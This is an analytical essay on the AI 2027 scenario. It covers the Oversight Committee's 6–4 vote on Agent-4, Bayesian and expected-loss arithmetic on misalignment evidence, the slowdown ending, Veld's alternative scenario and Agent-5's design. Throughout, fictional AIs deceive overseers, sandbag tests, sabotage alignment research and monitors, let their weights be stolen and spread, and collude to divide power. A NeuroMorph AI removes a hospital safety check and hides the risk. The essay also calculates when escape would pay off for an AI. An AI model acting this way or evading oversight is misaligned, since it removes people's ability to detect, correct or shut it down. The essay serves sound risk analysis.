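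Whether the outcome was settled before October depends more on how long alignment takes than on the theft. If a few months are enough, the October vote is a real chance to recover. If alignment takes years, neither a vote to slow down nor OpenBrain's six-month lead before the theft would be enough. The United States would need an agreement with China, which offers one in November. The outcome was settled before October only if alignment takes years and no American president would have accepted such an offer.

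## The Oversight Committee's vote to keep using Agent-4

The October vote happens only because OpenBrain catches Agent-4 working against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it "very plausible" that a real company would not catch it. Agent-4 is already somewhat better than people at AI research, a real company might look less hard, and an AI might be able to pass its goals to a successor with less sabotage and lying than in the story. The committee may therefore get a better warning than a real one would, and it still votes to keep using Agent-4.

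### How the warning reached the committee

The safety team's case rests mainly on the noise test and the probes. Random noise improves Agent-4's work on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks, so a general benefit from noise cannot explain the result. Alignment research requires Agent-4 to think about deception and takeover, but the probes for these topics sometimes fire during other work too.

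The models that the safety team deliberately misaligned make these findings harder to dismiss. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, these models provide "reasonably clear evidence" that a plotting AI would keep plotting through training without anyone being able to tell. This evidence does not show that Agent-4 is plotting.

Any one of these anomalies could be a quirk of a system nobody fully understands. The most worried researchers compile them in an internal memo. In tense meetings, they ask OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 while they run more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a replacement that people can understand and trust, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but do not act, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

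In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also reports that Agent-4 scored extremely high on tests of its ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most office jobs. By then AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to public anger. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders accuse the United States of creating "rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

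The leak makes it almost certain that decision-makers notice the danger, but it may do less to help them decide what to do, because the public is angry about several things at once. Someone who wants to stop AI because of lost jobs might accept unemployment payments instead, and someone worried about Chinese propaganda might distrust the whole campaign. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies respond to everyone with the same argument, that America is in an arms race and has to win it.

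### Who gets a vote

The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses, and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. The President's staff consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back down when OpenBrain's employees protest. The White House then announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed.

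On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo described the committee as the result of a bargain between the President and the company's chief executive. The President can threaten to take over the company using the Defense Production Act, and the chief executive can threaten to fight him in court and in public. Neither wants that fight, so they sign a contract that settles who decides what. The President appoints some of the members, and the chief executive and his people take other seats.

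The committee leaves out most of the people who want to stop. Kokotajlo said that the story gives the White House a large role and leaves Congress and the courts out of the loop. Legislators can issue subpoenas, but neither they nor the foreign governments demanding a pause can vote on Agent-4. The safety researchers only brief the committee, whose members include the executives they are trying to persuade.

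AI 2027 does not specify how many of the ten votes belong to OpenBrain. If the company's leaders hold half of them and vote together, they need only one government member to win. The government members also have reasons to keep using Agent-4, since the White House has spent months trying to beat China.

### The arguments and the compromise

The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, too fast for anyone to follow. Agent-4 may be misaligned, and the whole project now depends on it. They say that if OpenBrain keeps trusting it, there is a serious chance that AI will take over.

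Executives and less worried researchers reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that Agent-4 could not do much harm even if misaligned, since it runs in secure data centres and Agent-3 monitors it. Slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

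The claim that a treaty was out of reach is weaker than it sounds. Chinese diplomats had already approached the Americans about arms control, without success, and China had just joined the summits calling for a pause. China might have been insincere, or might have cheated, but the committee could have asked what terms China would accept before ruling a treaty out.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. OpenBrain would give Agent-4 more safety training and monitor it with better tools, while research continued at almost full speed. The plan lets undecided members respond to the memo without giving up the lead. But the safety team's experiments suggest that training may fail to correct a plotting AI, and the monitors are still weaker than Agent-4.

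### A 6–4 vote and some quick fixes

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 the other way. The public pressure and the evidence are the same in both endings, but two of the ten members vote differently.

OpenBrain then says its new safety measures will make its AI both more capable and more trustworthy. In practice, it changes the Spec, retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and stops when the warning signs go away. Agent-4 still has the same goals but is now more careful.

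Training acts on what researchers can detect, so it can remove the signs of the problem without solving it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare an AI in this position to a teenager who has learned to nod during a parent's lectures on politics. More lectures produce more nodding but do little to change what the teenager believes. Training an AI until a detector stops firing may also teach it to think in ways the detector misses.

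This makes the success of the fixes very weak evidence that Agent-4 is harmless. Suppose the warning signs had a 95% chance of disappearing if Agent-4 was harmless and a 90% chance if it was misaligned and had learned to hide it. Seeing them disappear should then lower a 31% estimate that Agent-4 was misaligned only to about 30%. The committee would need to see a result that a misaligned AI could not easily fake.

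People outside the *AI 2027* team have seen similar behaviour in games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. The designers reported that companies in the game usually start to race, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. OpenBrain does the same after the vote. This is modest support for the scenario, because players may take risks that real executives would not, and the *AI 2027* team also drew on wargames.

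Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people would catch the AIs before a takeover, because lies are hard to keep consistent and one copy in a conspiracy of many would eventually give the others away. Kokotajlo answered that people do catch the AIs in his story. The company sees the warning signs and patches them because it is in a race and has no conclusive proof.

Alexander added that people tend to explain such signs away. He said that ten years ago, many would have said to start worrying once an AI lied to people. AIs now lie regularly, and people treat it as a side effect of training. Alexander admitted that he does this too. He expects companies to train away each failure as it appears, until no further mistakes worry anyone.

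### How strong the evidence was

The executives are right that the evidence is inconclusive. To illustrate how much that matters, suppose a committee member initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned. Suppose also that the warning signs would be 90% likely to appear if it is misaligned and 50% likely if it is not. The 50% allows for a very high rate of false alarms, which is the executives' main complaint about the probes.

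Out of 100 such cases, Agent-4 would be misaligned in 20, and 18 of those would show the warning signs. It would be harmless in the other 80, and 40 of those would show them too. Of the 58 cases with warning signs, 18 involve a misaligned AI:

P(misaligned, given the signs) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40) ≈ 31%

Agent-4 is still more likely to be harmless than not, but the warning signs have raised the chance that it is misaligned from 20% to about 30%. Even if the probes fired just as often for a harmless AI as for a misaligned one, the chance would have stayed at 20% rather than fallen.

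The 50% may also be too generous to Agent-4. The noise test measures how well Agent-4 works, while the probes monitor what it is thinking about, so an innocent explanation for one result might not explain the other. If each had a 90% chance of flagging a misaligned AI and a 50% chance of flagging a harmless one, and their errors were independent, both warnings together would raise the chance of misalignment to 45%. Their errors are probably not fully independent, because researchers understand too little about how Agent-4 thinks and could misread both results for the same reason.

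The starting figure of 20% matters more, and the scenario's writers would not agree on it. On the same podcast, Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%, while Alexander put it at about 20%, partly because he thinks AIs might turn out roughly aligned without any special effort. Those estimates are for AI as a whole, not for the chance that one particular system is misaligned, but they show how far apart informed people can be. A committee member who started at 5% would reach about 9% after seeing the warning signs.

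### When continuing is the better bet

Whether to continue depends on the size of the possible losses as well as on the odds. In the simplest version of the choice, a misaligned Agent-4 takes over if OpenBrain keeps using it, and stopping prevents this but might cost America its lead. Continuing is then the better choice only if

P(misaligned) × loss from takeover < P(losing the lead) × loss from losing the lead

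Suppose a takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, and there is a 50% chance that stopping would lose the lead. If losing the lead counts as a loss of 1, stopping has an expected loss of 0.5, and continuing has an expected loss of 10 times the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned. The two are equal when that chance is 5%. At 31%, the expected loss from continuing is 3.1, about six times that from stopping. For a committee member to estimate the chance at 5% after seeing the warning signs, their earlier estimate would have to have been below about 3%.

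The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| How much worse a takeover is than losing the lead | Chance that stopping loses the lead | Stop if the chance of misalignment is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 50% | 5% |
| 10 times | 100% | 10% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 2 times | 100% | 50% |

With a 31% chance of misalignment, only the last row favours continuing. To accept that estimate and still want to continue, a committee member would have to think that losing to China was nearly as bad as losing control to an AI, or that Agent-4 would probably not take over even if it was misaligned. The executives make the second argument when they say that Agent-4 is under control, but they mostly argue about the quality of the evidence. Even if the evidence is inconclusive, it does not follow that the chance of misalignment is below 5%.

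A pause is more likely to make OpenBrain lose its lead if its rivals are close behind. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, a gap its writers thought better matched the industry at the start of 2026. But the country would lose less if the new leader were American, so OpenBrain's executives and the government's representatives would have different reasons to fear a pause.

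### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a misaligned Agent-4 would certainly take over. Continuing would be less dangerous if monitoring could usually prevent this. With a 31% chance of misalignment and the other numbers unchanged, monitoring would have to prevent a misaligned Agent-4 from taking over about 84% of the time to justify continuing. That would be difficult because Agent-4 guards the network and OpenBrain may be able to check only about a tenth of its computation.

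Stopping might also fail, because Agent-4 could have prepared for a shutdown or OpenBrain could build another misaligned AI in its place. Stopping would still be worth the risk of losing the lead if it reduced the chance of a takeover from 31% to below 26%.

A stronger case for continuing is that China's AI may be misaligned too. If DeepCent takes the lead and then loses control of its own AI, America will have given up its lead without preventing a takeover. On these numbers, continuing is the better choice if the chance that DeepCent's AI would take over is more than about 58%. DeepCent's AI is misaligned in the race ending. Kokotajlo said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that America could neither slow down alone and let China lead, nor race as fast as possible and lose control of its AIs. But if both countries' AIs may be misaligned, both also have a reason to stop together, which the committee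 has already dismissed as unlikely.

The rule also treats the vote as a single choice between stopping for good and continuing for good. The committee could have ordered a short investigation first. Suppose a two-week halt had a 10% chance of losing the lead and would show for certain whether Agent-4 was misaligned. OpenBrain would then need a full stop in only 31% of cases, and the expected loss would be about 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.26, roughly half that of stopping outright. Real tests would be less reliable, but in the slowdown ending outside researchers find decisive evidence within weeks. The time lost to an unnecessary pause would also be a smaller harm than a mistaken decision to continue, which might be impossible to undo.

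Delay may also be good in itself. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, recalls Kokotajlo saying that he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence arrived after 2030. The reviewer agrees. If they are right, a pause would give researchers time they badly need, but the rule counts that time only as a risk to the lead.

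The committee members do not bear all the losses. If OpenBrain falls behind, its leaders lose money and influence, and the officials who voted to stop take the blame. A takeover would harm everyone, including the public and foreign governments, which have no seat on the committee. Members who weighed mainly their own losses could vote to continue when the rule required them to stop.

### Why the story splits at this vote

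On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo called this vote the crucial turning point. By then AIs have taken over OpenBrain's research, and the evidence against them is worrying but inconclusive. Most companies would stop if they had clear proof, and without any evidence there would be nothing to vote on. The story can therefore go either way without changing anyone's abilities or knowledge.

The writers do not consider the two endings equally likely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that each step was their best guess at the most likely continuation, and they wrote the race ending first in this way. The team chose the 6–4 result in each ending, so the close margin is not an estimate of how a real committee would split.

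MIRI's reviewer thinks that the race ending is the only realistic path in the scenario and that the slowdown ending depends on several optimistic miracles. If so, two more votes to stop would have improved people's chances, but probably not enough to make them good.

After the vote, people still have most of the power they had before. The committee can meet again, OpenBrain's staff still run the data centres, and Congress is still investigating. But people have lost the evidence that prompted the vote, because the fixes to Agent-4 made the warning signs disappear. The safety team would need to find new signs before it could reopen the case, and Agent-4 is now more careful.

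Kokotajlo expects later warnings to have less effect. He said that by the time AIs are far more capable, they will have spread through the economy, and news of Chinese weapons will have frightened people further. If a committee will not stop for suspicious evidence while Agent-4 is still confined to OpenBrain, he sees little reason to think it would stop then.

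## What stopping Agent-4 would have required

After the committee's 6–4 vote in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 while looking for stronger evidence, because people who want to keep racing still have a lot of influence. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down later in October and has no aligned replacement until January 2028. These steps show what Kokotajlo and colleagues thought stopping Agent-4 would take.

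### Cutting the copies off from one another

OpenBrain starts by locking the shared memory bank, which Agent-4's copies use to exchange thoughts in a form people cannot read. The half a million copies then have to message each other in English on Slack, and weaker AIs are fast enough to read every message.

The lock matters because Agent-4's copies work against OpenBrain as a group. Individual copies are shut down all the time in ordinary research and do not resist. The group, however, tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as a company does while its employees come and go. After the lock, each copy may still be misaligned, but the copies cannot easily coordinate.

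The lock also produces evidence. Agent-4 has told many lies, and copies that cannot consult one another have to invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised too many false alarms.

Locking the memory is much less disruptive than a shutdown because Agent-4 keeps working. In the race ending, the chief executive promises better monitoring at almost full speed as a compromise. Locking the memory would have fit that compromise, but nobody suggests it.

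### Questioning versions that cannot agree on a story

OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its alignment team larger and less prone to groupthink. They re-examine Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate each one, and ask them all the same questions about that work.

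The versions of Agent-4 all choose the simplest lie, that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand. The researchers are experts in the field, so they ask detailed follow-up questions. The versions contradict one another because they have had no chance to agree on the details.

Copies of one AI might invent the same lie without talking, which would make this method weaker than questioning human suspects in separate rooms. Asking many questions helps. If two versions had a 90% chance of matching on each answer, independently of the others, they would match on all of 10 answers about 35% of the time, but on all of 30 only about 4%. Answers should also differ more between versions from different weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the researchers could also make small random changes to each version's weights.

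Using the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and hidden the results. It wanted to use them to give the next AI Agent-4's goals instead of those in the Spec. The results are complicated, but people can understand them. They are much stronger evidence than the probe warnings the committee had, which might have been false alarms, because researchers can check whether the hidden techniques work.

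OpenBrain's leaders finally agree to shut Agent-4 down, and the company restarts Agent-3. Kokotajlo and colleagues think most people would have needed far less evidence.

### Building a replacement that people can read

The larger team can explore dozens of research ideas at once. It puts the most resources into returning to readable reasoning, and this work produces Safer-1. The new model starts from the same basic training as Agent-2, without the unreadable memory and reasoning that OpenBrain added in March.

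OpenBrain uses paraphrasers to reword Safer-1's English thoughts so that the AI can't easily hide messages in them. For large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 makes the plan, another explains it, and a third carries it out.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training mostly rewards the same things as Agent-4's did. But researchers can now read its thoughts and see which parts of the Spec it has adopted. They change the training, build another model, and read its thoughts too. With hundreds more researchers on the project, they go through many misaligned models before producing Safer-2 in January 2028. It is aligned, readable, and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

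Kokotajlo and colleagues list techniques that the new training might use. For example, OpenBrain might spend 40% of its computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%, or limit what an AI knows about its own situation during parts of training, so that the AI is less able to fake good behaviour.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do this work without AI, so in their story AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. OpenBrain even uses Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because it believes it can keep Agent-4 under control. Agent-4 has already sabotaged alignment research, so the plan works only if the researchers notice any further sabotage.

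### The price of slowing down

Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so OpenBrain loses its two-month lead. By December, OpenBrain's best AI is only about as capable as DeepCent's.

OpenBrain makes up for this with more computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Another 20% is in American hands, but it is in small clusters, in critical use, or otherwise too hard to move.

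The merger happens quickly only because the rival companies cooperate. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments because they also get places in the merged project. They think OpenBrain's safety record is worse than OpenBrain does, which gives them a reason to want some control over the company. If one of them had fought the order in court, the merger might have been delayed for months while DeepCent kept advancing.

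The extra computing power slowly restores the American lead. By February 2028, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas, but by this point AIs do the research in both countries, so computing power matters more.

Slowing down also creates a political risk. The merger puts most of America's AI computing power under a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, and some of the people involved fantasise about taking over the world. They could do it by training the AIs to be secretly loyal to a few people. Readable reasoning makes that harder to hide. The committee also requires all its members to approve changes to the Spec, and lets them see one another's conversations with the AIs.

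China fears that America will build a lead China can never close, and considers going to war to prevent that. The two governments discuss a mutual slowdown but don't reach an agreement, so the race continues.

In April 2028, OpenBrain takes a similar gamble. Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, which is much smarter than any person, and its human overseers cannot keep up with its work. The tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them. Some researchers beg for more time and do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. If Safer-4 were misaligned, they would not find out until it was too late.

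The October vote gives people about six more months and a better understood AI to build on, but the race continues. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned only because AI 2027 assumes that the new methods work.

### Not a plan to follow

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend slowing down in this way. They think it rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they describe the ending as muddling through with a lot of luck. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something similar, and asked both companies to publish their own scenarios.

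A good ending would have required luck at several separate points. Suppose, for illustration, that the memory lock had an 80% chance of working, the investigation an 80% chance of finding proof, the shutdown a 90% chance of being complete, and OpenBrain a 50% chance of building an aligned successor before the race forced it to act. The chance that all four go well is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 29%. Even if Agent-4 did nothing to resist, so that the first three were certain to succeed, the chance would be only 50%.

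### Why Agent-4 lets this happen

Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain and guards its network. In the race ending, its successor outmanoeuvres two governments. Yet in the slowdown ending, Agent-4's lies are exposed and OpenBrain switches it off. An AI capable enough to win in the race ending should also have been able to prevent the slowdown.

Kokotajlo had considered this objection before publication and decided not to change the story. When a reader raised it in an online discussion, he offered several possible explanations:

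- Agent-4 might be very good at AI research but much worse at company politics.
- The committee might decide to lock the memory out of Agent-4's sight, leaving it no time to react.
- Escaping or hacking the data centres while people were still gathering evidence would have been extremely risky.

He added that if Agent-4 could win the vote through persuasion, the result would be the race ending. The objection would then be a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

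The reader answered that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 if there was a real chance the committee would vote to stop. Agent-4 could have hidden a way back into the network, or let a competitor steal it and then claimed the thief was too good to stop. It could also have leaked embarrassing facts about the people who wanted to stop, or given better advice to their opponents. The reader doubted that OpenBrain could have planned, coded and tested the memory lock without Agent-4 noticing, since Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity.

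Kokotajlo agreed that these strategies were plausible, though he was not sure they were low-risk. None of them had come up in the team's wargames, which he thought might reflect a lack of imagination among the players. He called the argument the best objection the team had received.

The explanation about politics is reasonable, because in the race ending Agent-5 manipulates the government and Agent-4 never has to. Agent-4 also makes mistakes. It expects researchers to use the noise test, so it deliberately does badly on some unrelated tasks to make its poor alignment work look normal. But it guesses wrong about which tasks they will use for comparison, and the test exposes it.

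The idea of a surprise lock is less convincing. The safety team circulated its memo in September and a newspaper published the story in October, so Agent-4 had plenty of warning that people might restrict it and could have prepared without knowing the date.

Whether Agent-4 should take the risk depends on how likely people are to catch it. Suppose it expects a 50% chance that the committee will stop it, and counts staying in charge of OpenBrain's research as worth 1. Doing nothing is then worth 0.5. A hidden copy elsewhere would have far fewer chips, so suppose that surviving only as an escaped copy is worth 0.2. If Agent-4 makes a copy and nobody notices, its prospects are worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If people catch it and it loses everything, then making the copy is worthwhile when

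(1 − chance of detection) × 0.6 > 0.5

That requires the chance of detection to be below about 17%. Agent-4 itself watches the network for intruders, so it might well expect the chance to be lower.

In a footnote to the original scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave other reasons why an AI might escape. It might find that aligning a successor is too hard. It might expect a company in a race to respond to a failed escape with hasty fixes. Copies outside the data centres could also act faster, because they would no longer need human approval.

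### The version in which Agent-4 fights back

In January 2026, Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending, and that this was a flaw. He was commenting on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Steven Veld wrote on a research training programme with help from the *AI 2027* team. Veld's two main changes are that Agent-4 resists and that OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, each one month behind. He also assumed that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently.

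Before Agent-4 exists, an AI made by NeuroMorph causes a public scandal. While updating software for a hospital's medication system, it removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The company's records show that the AI knew the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Congress then requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for security testing.

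In September, as the evidence against it builds, Agent-4 prepares to leave OpenBrain. Escaping alone would leave it with few chips and no allies, so it weakens OpenBrain's defences and lets Chinese hackers steal a full copy of Agent-4. Nobody at OpenBrain notices the theft. In China, the copy secretly allies with DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned.

The leak to the press comes on 10 October, after the theft, and OpenBrain then locks the shared memory. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other. Within a week they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to design. Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is plotting, but Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records and casts doubt on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but they conclude that more training probably would not change a plotting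 AI's goals, so the only safe remedy would be to shut it down and start again.

The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. That is a lower standard of proof than OpenBrain's leaders want in the slowdown ending. DeepCent also freezes its copies, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to computers around the world. In November it publishes them openly and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen begin using it, including some that fear American dominance.

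The President sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and Elara-3 helps America regain the lead. In December, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally decide that they cannot start a war big enough for them to take over, so they make a deal with Elara-3. The Chinese AI gets 50% of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 and its human allies get the rest. The American government knows about this deal, but the public hears only about a treaty to control AI.

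| | Slowdown ending | January 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| How Agent-4 responds | It lies but stays in OpenBrain's data centres | It lets China steal a copy, then spreads worldwide |
| Evidence against it | Convinces even OpenBrain's leaders | Remains ambiguous |
| Replacement | Safer-1, which OpenBrain has to build | Elara-3, which a rival has already built |
| Who gains computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
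| What people keep | Earth and most of space | Earth and a quarter of space |

Kokotajlo thought this version moved a little too fast and was a little too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things happen in the team's wargames. He suggested America might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. Veld thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case the AIs would have attempted a takeover, but he chose the version in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to work out.

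The happier outcome depends heavily on Elara-3. Elaris had kept its AI's reasoning readable until the summer, then used NeuroMorph's research to keep the AI aligned when it switched to a less readable form. Veld acknowledged that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He changed Agent-4's behaviour and the number of competitors at the same time, so readers can't tell from his story how much each change matters.

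### Whether October 2027 was still reversible

If Agent-4 stays in OpenBrain's data centres, as it does in the slowdown ending, people can still reverse course in October. OpenBrain controls every copy of Agent-4, so it can isolate, question and turn off all of them. The main uncertainty is whether OpenBrain can build an aligned replacement in time. Delaying the committee's vote by a week would not change that uncertainty, but it would give Agent-4 more time to work on its successor.

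If Agent-4 has already let someone steal it, the committee can still shut it down at OpenBrain but cannot delete the stolen copy. The last date for a complete shutdown would then be in September or very early October, when only OpenBrain's staff knew about the memo. In Veld's version, that window lasts a few days, because Agent-4 acts on its plan as soon as the memo circulates. OpenBrain's leaders would have had to stop Agent-4 on evidence they considered too weak.

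People could partly recover even after missing that date. In the January 2026 scenario, they still direct Elara-3, hold most of the world's computing power and prevent a takeover, but they never regain control of Agent-4. They would probably do worse if Agent-4 escaped in the original story, where OpenBrain has no strong American rival. OpenBrain would have to start again with Safer-1, while DeepCent could be using an AI at least as good as Agent-4.

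The committee would not know which situation it was in, since nobody in Veld's version detects the theft, but this need not change its decision. On the earlier figures for the vote, stopping is worth the risk to the lead if it cuts the chance of a takeover from 31% to below 26%. Resistance from Agent-4 would justify continuing only if it made the reduction smaller than that.

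## Agent-4 designs Agent-5 and OpenBrain deploys it

After the October vote in the race ending, Agent-4's main task is to design its replacement, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, while Agent-4 wants it to serve Agent-4. Either outcome requires successor alignment, which means making the next AI system pursue the goals its designer intends. Agent-4 achieves this within weeks, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027.

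### An AI that does not know its own goals

At first Agent-4 knows little more than people do about how an AI's goals work, and it has only a few unreliable ways to change them. It also has no simple goal to pass on. Training has given it many drives, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and gaining knowledge, and some of them conflict. Some may be habits that Agent-4 would drop if it thought about them, and others may only be means to something else. To copy its values into Agent-5, Agent-4 would first have to decide which drives are its real goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as a philosophical problem as well as a technical one, and they think people's motives are just as complicated.

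Agent-4 postpones most of these questions by building Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 will gather power and resources and remove threats, so that the copies of Agent-4 can keep growing and decide later what they want.

Giving Agent-5 a single goal makes Agent-4's task easier, because Agent-4 only has to settle whom Agent-5 serves. It also makes Agent-5 more dangerous to people. Agent-4 sees the Spec as a nuisance, but Agent-5 does not care about it at all. Agent-5 is also less likely to make the kind of slip that led to the safety team's memo, because it has one clear goal rather than Agent-4's jumble of drives.

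### Eighteen million researchers against ten

The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 now think at about 60 times human speed, up from 50 in September. Together they do as much thinking as 18 million people, or 1.8 million for each of OpenBrain's roughly ten alignment researchers. Each copy is also better at AI research than any person.

The ratio overstates Agent-4's advantage, because most of the copies have other work to do and they all compete for chips to run experiments. Lifland gave AXRP a much lower figure in August 2026, guessing that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thinking into aligning its successor as human researchers would, after adjusting for quality. Even without that adjustment, about 170 copies, or roughly one in 1,800, would be enough to reach his figure.

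The copies of Agent-3 that assist the human researchers can write experiments quickly. But the researchers cannot trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so people have to judge the results. More copies of Agent-3 would mostly produce more results for the same ten people to judge.

Agent-4 has to conceal its purpose, but it can do most of the work openly because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research on making it follow the Spec. The weaker AIs read most of this research, understand some of it, and flag some of Agent-4's claims as suspicious. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 says the work is too complicated for humans, which is true of some of it. It avoids a clear answer because people might use the same discoveries to align Agent-4 itself. The safety team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which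 OpenBrain ignores.

### How Agent-4 rebuilds itself

Agent-4 makes its discoveries in mechanistic interpretability. It first experiments on tiny neural networks until it understands how they work, then finds simpler programs that do the same job. It looks for methods that still work on larger networks and then applies them to itself. The field suits Agent-4 because progress depends more on thought than on computing power and people find the results hard to follow.

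These discoveries also make AI more capable. Ordinary training improves a network through many small changes that must each help immediately, so it can get stuck on a mediocre design that no small change improves. A designer who understands the network can make a large change. Language models also tend to learn narrow rules of thumb where a general method would work better. For example, they are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator, and Agent-4 could build an exact calculator into its successor.

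Agent-5 is partly a neural network and partly a conventional computer program with long, obscure code. Each copy is twice as far ahead of the best human AI researcher as that researcher is ahead of a typical OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies, which share a memory and work together almost as one mind.

### What the committee saw in November

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate on alignment and control issues". There is no second vote in the story. Agent-5 reads the company's messages and emails, learns what kind of evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure the committee never sees any. It also makes a polished case for trusting itself, with flaws too subtle for people to find. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

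Agent-5 also shows the committee prototypes of what it could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, design very profitable products, and lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf. For the military, it could develop weapons and launch cyberattacks on China.

The committee is easy to persuade because it decided in October that Agent-4 was probably safe, and nothing bad has visibly happened since. DeepCent is now three months behind, up from two, and China is offering large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. The longer lead would make a pause less risky than it was in October, but the committee sees a chance to win. It gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas and leaves the monitoring system in place.

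### Code that people can read but not understand

OpenBrain officially uses Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is working with Agent-5 and the other two are obsolete. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so the company finds it hard to justify spending more on a less capable monitor. As a result, Agent-2 does most of the checking. It is the AI most likely to be honest, but it is far too weak for the job and tends to repeat the company's official position.

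OpenBrain could try to build a better monitor by applying the techniques behind Agent-5 to Agent-3. But Agent-3 does not understand those techniques well enough to do this, and OpenBrain can't rely on Agent-4 or Agent-5 to build a monitor meant to check them.

Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it, though it has not yet compromised the data centres. It stops short of showing people fake code, because they might find out. OpenBrain's staff can still read all the code, but they cannot understand it. The readable reasoning in the slowdown ending is more useful, because researchers can follow a plan the AI wrote in English.

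After the deployment, people no longer have a trustworthy source of evidence about their most powerful AIs. The noise test and the probes that caught Agent-4 in September were unreliable, but they did not depend on Agent-4's honesty. By late November, the tests and explanations come from Agent-4 or Agent-5, or from AIs too weak to judge them. People are now much less likely to notice the danger, which is one of the three conditions for recovery, although OpenBrain's staff still run the data centres and the committee can still order a shutdown.

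### What refusing Agent-5 would have required

Before it could refuse deployment, the committee would have needed tests that Agent-4 and Agent-5 had not built. If ten separate teams each designed a test with a 50% chance of catching a misaligned Agent-5, and the tests failed independently, all ten would miss it only about once in 1,000 cases. If Agent-5 had shaped all ten tests, they could all miss it for the same reason, and passing ten would be no more reassuring than passing one.

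OpenBrain had some of what it needed for independent tests of Agent-5. Its safety team had already built deliberately misaligned models, so it could have thrown out any test that failed to catch them. Outside researchers could have designed more tests, as they do in the slowdown ending. But Agent-5 is a new kind of system, and a test that works on ordinary neural networks might not work on a mixture of network and code.

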